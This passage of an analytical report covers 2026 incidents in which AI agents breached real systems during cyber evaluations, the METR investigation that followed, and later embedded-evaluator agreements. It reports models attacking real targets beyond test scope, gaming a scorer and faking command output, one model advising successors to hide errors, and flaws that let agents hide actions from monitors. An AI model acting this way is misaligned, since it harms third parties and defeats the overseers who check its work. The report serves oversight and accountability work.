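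Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Security practitioners cited in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said OpenAI had left open what standards and governance the industry should adopt. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident should never have occurred and that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to it.

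### Tests in other organisations' environments

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three breaches, the earliest dating from April. All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

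In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. It recognised that the target was real but carried on in all four of its runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. In the last, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

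On 29 July, two days after Anthropic reported its own breach to Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar one. An OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target's. The descriptions of the two breaches are so alike that both labs' models may have been doing the same exercise. According to a post on third-party testing by OpenAI (2026), Irregular also reported related incidents involving other labs in the same environment.

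In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system during a test. The cause was a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu.

UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access because it wanted them to find their own tools, as a human attacker would. It listed the networks they could attack but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. It later identified 19 events that went beyond the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Anthropic has acknowledged that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

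| Case | Who ran the test | Who had to contain it | How it came to light | Time to public disclosure | Who learned of it directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced an alert to the same agents | 10 days from the start of the break-in, 1 day from making the link | Hugging Face, the maker of the package software, owners of other affected services |
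| Claude models and three organisations | Anthropic, with Irregular | Irregular and Anthropic | Anthropic reviewed old test runs | At least 3 months from the first breach, 6 days from discovery | Irregular and two of the three organisations by 30 July |
| OpenAI model and a real website | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular identified it | 6 days from Irregular's notice to OpenAI | OpenAI and affected third parties |
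| GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 on the open internet | UK AISI | UK AISI | The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers | 7 days from detection | OpenAI, 6 days after detection |
| Meta model and another organisation's system | An independent testing company | The testing company, on Meta's account | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed an intrusion on its own. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed theirs. Smaller victims therefore depended on someone reading the test records, and Anthropic read its records closely only after another lab's accident.

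Delays in communication between testers and labs also matter. UK AISI detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. A reporting deadline that starts when the lab learns of an incident would have started only then.

Anthropic said that either it or its contractor could have prevented the breaches by checking the internet connections beforehand or watching the tests as they ran. It said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which leaves open who was actually at fault. Treating the lab as solely responsible is a sensible rule for planning, because the lab decides to remove a model's safeguards and can refuse to supply the model until it has seen proof that the environment is sealed.

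Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. On 30 July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep treating the targets as simulated, and they had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Even when a contractor leaves a connection open, only the lab can change how its model responds to finding it.

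### Three investigators for six days

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to examine the Hugging Face case. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI invited them back once so that it could answer questions about how it had assembled the data, and again to provide a fuller set after they pointed out gaps.

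For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full written reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

They needed that access because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. METR says the team had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". The team mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of the AI analyst's summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that this was intentional, but an investigation into misbehaving models is weaker if it has to rely on a closely related model.

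The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but they had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

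In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) instead described the models as trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. A lab that thinks its models were stealing answers will hide the answers better, but if the models were trying to fool the scorer, it would probably help more to remove impossible tasks and reward models for reporting them. OpenAI has since said that it is expanding that kind of training.

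The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false command output, although every example the investigators saw was a small, easily noticed experiment. The investigators did not see any agent succeed in altering the original records. Anyone investigating a future incident would have to establish that the original records had not been altered before trusting the transcripts.

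OpenAI limited the team to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the scope excluded other questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The scope also excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that the review covered only 7 to 13 July. METR gives OpenAI's official period as 26 June to 13 July but says that nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

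The outside investigation therefore covered what the agents did but not who should have stopped them. The public knows about the advice of 27 June only because OpenAI disclosed it, and the reasons for it may not become public unless California's lawsuit reveals them.

OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the team's private report to the company had more than 100. METR says that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. It also admits that its worry about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders after future accidents affected some of its drafting and editing choices.

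Critics objected that three people were too few, that the questions were too narrow, and that an investigation isn't independent if its subject can edit the result. Some wanted investigators to have powers like those of government air-accident investigators. But OpenAI twice widened the team's access when asked, and the team published findings that embarrassed the company. METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent. It is better than having only OpenAI's account, but nearly all the information about responsibility still comes from that account.

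METR has proposed a more regular process, in which labs log such incidents and independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the lab's own investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants these investigations to establish what drove the misbehaviour and how training produced it. The Hugging Face review examined what drove the misbehaviour, but the training runs were out of scope. Anthropic has discussed with METR a review of Anthropic's own incidents that would include all the transcripts and some access to the models. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning that review.

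### How the work changed

The clearest changes affect what must happen before a risky test begins. OpenAI removed ExploitGym from its list of available tests. In August, it extended its strictest security requirements to all cyber-related work, and much of that work stayed paused until it could meet them.

On 4 August, OpenAI promised in a post to review testing by outsiders. The review would cover how to identify higher-risk tests, agree their scope, and assess requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover what to expect of testers on isolation, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting an incident. The post contained no rules on these subjects yet. Three days later, OpenAI said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work.

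After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. By the end of August, it had asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to specific practices before resuming.

A contractor running a new capture-the-flag exercise on an unreleased Claude model must by default use a hardened environment with no internet access, and it should verify the configuration before every evaluation. It first has the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. It also confirms that the exercise has a solution. The instructions to the model state which targets and actions are allowed. During the test, an automated monitor given those limits checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds the limits, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.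 Anthropic says it follows the same practices for its internal tests.

The lab's manager for outside assessments used to need only a good tester and a signed contract. Now the lab also needs a security engineer to decide whether the contractor's evidence that its tests are isolated is good enough. Anthropic has promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors.

Monitoring changed because both labs had concentrated on other risks. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It admits that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The oversight is understandable, since a simulated network contains no customer data or model weights and looks like a poor target for thieves, but the danger came from the model inside it. Anthropic had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts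 after the tests, and it has now built a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the action takes place.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also adding misalignment to its incident response plan. The new protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. Such a protocol could have helped on-call staff on 27 June. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee have roles in reviewing the repairs, though OpenAI has not said what either recommended.

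### Realistic tests and contained tests

UK AISI had a good reason to provide internet access, since a model tested in a sealed network may score lower than it would if a criminal were using it. Anthropic's practices still permit internet access for some tests of unreleased models, but Anthropic and the evaluator must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond the test's limits. This requirement gives Anthropic more say over how outsiders design their tests.

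Instructions involve a similar trade-off. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so evidence of a real connection could look simulated. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of saying there is no connection. This improvement is easy to make, but a criminal would give no such instruction, and a model that obeys it may not use all of its abilities.

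In OpenAI's own experiment, running ExploitGym with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is good for customers, but it also means that a test under those conditions shows little about how the model behaves without them.

Checking that every task has a solution is difficult too. METR points out that it isn't always easy to tell whether someone could exploit a given software flaw. A lab could keep only tasks that a person or an earlier model has solved, but the test would then be less informative about a model that can do things nobody has done before.

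Testers can reduce the conflict by measuring ability and conduct separately. To measure ability, they can put copies of the useful tools and websites inside a sealed network. To measure conduct, they can set an impossible task, leave what looks like a way out, and see whether the model stops. Anthropic has added one such deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release checks. The model may still recognise that it is being tested, as it may in any other test.

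### Security and outside scrutiny

Tighter security can also exclude independent testers. Anthropic paused its internal cyber evaluations only briefly, while outsiders had to wait for new conditions before they could test unreleased models again. The conditions are reasonable, but they require skilled staff, extra computing and constant supervision. A government institute can probably meet them, but a university group may not be able to, which could leave the labs with fewer independent testers to choose from.

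OpenAI cut off access to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, a natural precaution after the model had broken out of its environment. The investigators then couldn't question it or rerun its tasks under different conditions, which would have been one of the best ways to learn why it behaved as it did. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. Anthropic initially planned to release only one transcript, with light redactions, because the others could expose the organisations its models had attacked.

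The testing incidents of 2026 support holding everyone who runs such tests, including the labs, to the same standard, and give little support for keeping the tests inside the labs. Four of the five cases happened in other organisations' environments, which a lab could cite as evidence that outsiders can't contain these models. But the worst breach came from OpenAI's own environment and lasted for days after staff had seen warning signs. UK AISI's monitoring caught its problem three days after the evaluation began.

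Outside evaluators could also work on the lab's own secured systems, which Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to allow. They would then not need their own sealed environment, but they would depend on the lab for everything they could see.

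## What can embedded evaluators see, and who controls what they publish?

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside the lab, with access to its internal systems and people. In the pathogen case, an ordinary outside tester would get the finished classifier and a set of questions to attack it with. An embedded evaluator might also read the raw results of the novice trial and the biologists' messages to each other about it, and ask why the company treated the model as over the threshold.

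On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained the purpose of such access. Evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic's description is a useful standard for the agreements that followed, because both companies had promised roughly the same things.

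Google made a weaker promise when it signed the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A company can keep that promise by hiring an auditor without providing a desk or a login, so the accord doesn't commit Google DeepMind to embedded evaluation.

### An early trial at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried embedding evaluators on a small scale before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. This was separate from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI laptops that never left the building.

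METR and Redwood found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to get around its security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. A tester without access to the code would probably have struggled to find either problem. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

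The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose anything OpenAI removed. An evaluator can therefore have excellent access and still be unable to tell outsiders what it found, so any agreement needs to address access and publication rights separately.

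### Anthropic: Faculty, then METR

Anthropic's first named partner was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic was still working out many of the details when it announced the partnership, and said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

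METR got the first detailed terms for this kind of access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

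Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text. This is a clear improvement on the summer trial at OpenAI. If METR objected to a redaction in the chapter on monitoring, for example, readers would at least know to treat that chapter with more suspicion.

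Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Publication | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | Unclear |
| Highest | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

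SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic had introduced Faculty's role with a description of access "comparable to an employee's", but METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier in October, so Faculty did not yet have that access.

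Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work quite well, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its evaluators and decline to renew their invitation.

### The argument over editorial control

Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said the main obstacle was that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The companies also worried that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival.

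Both labs have since defended some control over information. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf. OpenAI says it developed its procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments.

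The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own position, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, said that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he asked colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already made a public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

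### OpenAI's four assessments

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a research lab that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | What misaligned behaviour appears in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behaviour its monitors missed? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in a training run? |
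| Length | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Staff | Six | Unclear | Number unclear; OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers, number unclear |
| Access | Selected models and training snapshots, training data and rewards, monitoring records, approved employees | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; written reasoning, selected tests, old transcripts, safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
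| Publication | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Unclear | Transluce controls the text, OpenAI may request redactions, and no results on internal-only models | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI links the programme to the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The programme may well satisfy the accord, but it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

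The largest gap in evaluators' access may be Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read it and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Unlike test results, Slack messages could show that an engineer had warned about a model's behaviour a month before it appeared in testing. An evaluator needs to know this to judge how well the company responds to warnings.

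OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. There is some evidence that it will, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and deeper access.

### Scope, conversations and redactions

At OpenAI, each engagement starts with an agreed scope, and the company supplies what it thinks that scope requires. Within its chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to do. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is narrower than METR's own proposal, which described a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed to a second, wider assessment of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

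Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, because it has to expect readers to ask about each refusal, but Transluce still won't have the data it was denied.

The rules for conversations are tighter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If someone outside that group approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

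Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week in October. If the monitoring records show a gap, Apollo can report the gap. If those records are outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it asked for an attestation and didn't get one, and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and readers from mistakes, because an engineer can be wrong about why a monitor was off. It also lets the company keep a true but embarrassing statement out of the report.

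OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if supplying it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has agreed not to withhold or redact data merely because they are unfavourable. An outsider would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken this promise, since a bad result about a new training method is both unfavourable and commercially sensitive.

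Transluce's agreement is the most detailed on disputes. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that a disagreement over access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, which gives its directors a second source of evidence, one the executives have not edited.

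OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but they let OpenAI reject individual assessors of its own models. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of OpenAI's internal research models took part in the Hugging Face attack, so Transluce could not publish results on the kind of model that did the most damage in 2026 unless OpenAI chose to release it.

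### What Apollo could establish

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely continue building frontier models. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the controls on either. Together the claims form the basic structure of a safety case, and each needs different evidence.

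The developer has to claim that training did not reward subversion. Apollo will get records of reinforcement learning runs, including the model's reasoning and rewards, so it could check whether episodes in which the model hid a mistake earned more than similar ones in which it admitted the mistake. OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. A clear pattern of rewarded concealment would refute the developer's claim, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because a model can also learn a bad habit from rewards that each look harmless.

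Next, strong tests must fail to provoke subversion. Apollo will be able to query several snapshots from training, so it may find out when a behaviour appeared. Its earlier research with OpenAI showed that models can behave differently when they know they are being tested, and embedding the tester doesn't remove that problem. The agreed wording is also slightly easier to satisfy than Apollo's original. In October, Apollo wanted the tests to suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion, but OpenAI's November description requires only that the tests "do not elicit" it.

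The third claim is that models never attempted subversion while employees were using them. That is hard to support from a sample of transcripts. Suppose, hypothetically, that the company's staff ran a million sessions and Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts without finding an attempt. Apollo could rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 0.1%, but that would still allow up to about 1,000 attempts.

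That estimate also assumes that the readers recognise subversion when they see it. If they spot only half of the real attempts, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 2,000 sessions. The assumption rests on Apollo's remaining claim, that a model planning subversion would reveal it in reasoning that monitors can detect. Apollo could test this by planting examples and counting how many the monitors catch, although a planted example may be easier to spot than a real one. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected when told to evade the monitors, which is evidence against a strong version of Apollo's claim.

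The assessment could disprove any of the four claims with a good counterexample, but it can support them only for particular models and a particular period. Those limits were disputed within three weeks of the announcement. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described work covering training, evaluations and internal deployment. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the full assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

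Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), a member of OpenAI's technical staff replied that the part in question was the complete training run of a frontier model. Nightingale concluded that the access might be too limited for Apollo to reach a definitive finding.

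Both descriptions could be accurate. A complete training run provides a lot of evidence and might be enough to test the claim about rewards, but it can't show what models did afterwards, when employees used them for ordinary work. The two sides had planned the assessment in two stages, so they may also disagree about the stage at which each kind of evidence comes, though Meinke's complaint was about the whole scope. Because Apollo had secured the right to explain its limits publicly, outsiders learned of the problem in the first weeks instead of having to infer it from a thin final report.

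### The employees on the other side

An embedded evaluator creates work for the lab's staff. At OpenAI, Lama Ahmad's frontier assurance team is the natural choice to manage the agreements. Engineers have to set up accounts, find records and explain what they mean. Someone with authority has to sign attestations, and reviewers, probably including lawyers and security staff, have to decide which passages are confidential. These people can improve or weaken an assessment without editing its conclusions. For example, an engineer may save the evaluators a week by mentioning that a data set leaves out crashed runs, or let them publish a mistake by answering only the literal question.

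Anthropic and OpenAI have different defaults for whether ordinary employees can share information with METR. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, apart from the excluded categories, so an engineer can discuss most of her work with a METR researcher. At OpenAI, employees who aren't on a list of approved people must get permission first.

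That matters more at OpenAI because the company dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

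OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published, in a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

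The researchers reject this. Korbak said a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

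Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, because the company has not published its evidence. Disappearing messages fit a leak, but they also fit ordinary caution by people who were criticising their employer. The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right, because people who can't tell what they are allowed to say will tend to say less. Even if the three did break the rules, the rules were unclear enough that the person whose job was to talk to METR says he doesn't know which conversation was the problem.

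OpenAI's new list of contacts could partly help, because an approved employee who uses the official channel has some proof of permission. The dismissed researchers think the list does more to help the company hide things. California's whistleblower law adds little protection for employees who talk to an embedded evaluator, because the evaluator is neither a public authority nor a manager at the lab.

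The subject of the alleged leak is also awkward for Anthropic. The three researchers had warned OpenAI about possible new architectures that could make models more capable but much harder to understand. Architecture is among the information Anthropic withholds from METR because it considers the risk of a leak high. If a new design made a model's reasoning unreadable, METR could presumably see this in its tests but might not be able to learn the cause.

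### Who pays, and who else does business with the lab

On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. Under Anthropic's similar standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

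Faculty meets the condition on ownership because Accenture owns it. The condition on other business is much harder for it to meet. Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the developers whose models its clients want. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the partnership is not exclusive and that Accenture intends to do similar work for other AI developers. Working for more developers would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but not less dependent on the AI industry.

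Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, citing its urgency, and says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Anthropic plans to spend $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year. Even if no payment ever depends on a finding, an Accenture team that produced an alarming report would know how large its company's relationship with Anthropic was.

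METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and planned to use its own money for its work at Anthropic. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's conditions don't address these ties. Such ties are weaker evidence of bias than a direct payment, but they are a reason for METR to disclose its donors and its staff's connections, and for labs to use several evaluators with different backgrounds.

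Transluce is also working without payment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space, which would be hard for it to avoid because nobody else can run its unreleased models. Goodfire looks more like a supplier. It will use its own software to help OpenAI debug training runs, which thezvi thought resembled contract work. According to the same post, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Refusing the offer is a point in Goodfire's favour, but a company that helps fix a training run is badly placed to judge later whether the run was safe.

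Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the terms of the assessment are a bigger problem than money, because a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what the assessors examine or offer each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but Transluce's and Apollo's own descriptions of their terms support much of the criticism. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a lab depends on it for accounts, workspace and material to examine. Anthropic also chose its own evaluators.

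### Questions without an evaluator

As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments is meant to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine models, tests and monitors instead. A check on commitments could cover cases like GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI continued some work on the model under tighter controls although a strict reading of its framework called for a halt. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the internal discussion, find out what the Safety Advisory Group advised, and judge whether OpenAI had followed its rule or reinterpreted it.

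Transluce's planned follow-up comes closest, because it should include how test results affect release decisions. At Anthropic, METR may publish on the company's practices as well as its models, and Anthropic has said that embedded evaluators can verify its commitments. It is not yet clear whether METR will do so systematically.

OpenAI's programme also concentrates on alignment and monitoring. Its embedded evaluators don't assess whether a novice could still get help with a pathogen, or how well the company protects its model weights from theft. Outside testers cover parts of these subjects under ordinary contracts, without seeing the company's internal records.

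Neither lab has asked an evaluator to find out whether its employees feel free to report a problem. Finding out would require the private interviews METR proposed in October, with people the company had not picked.
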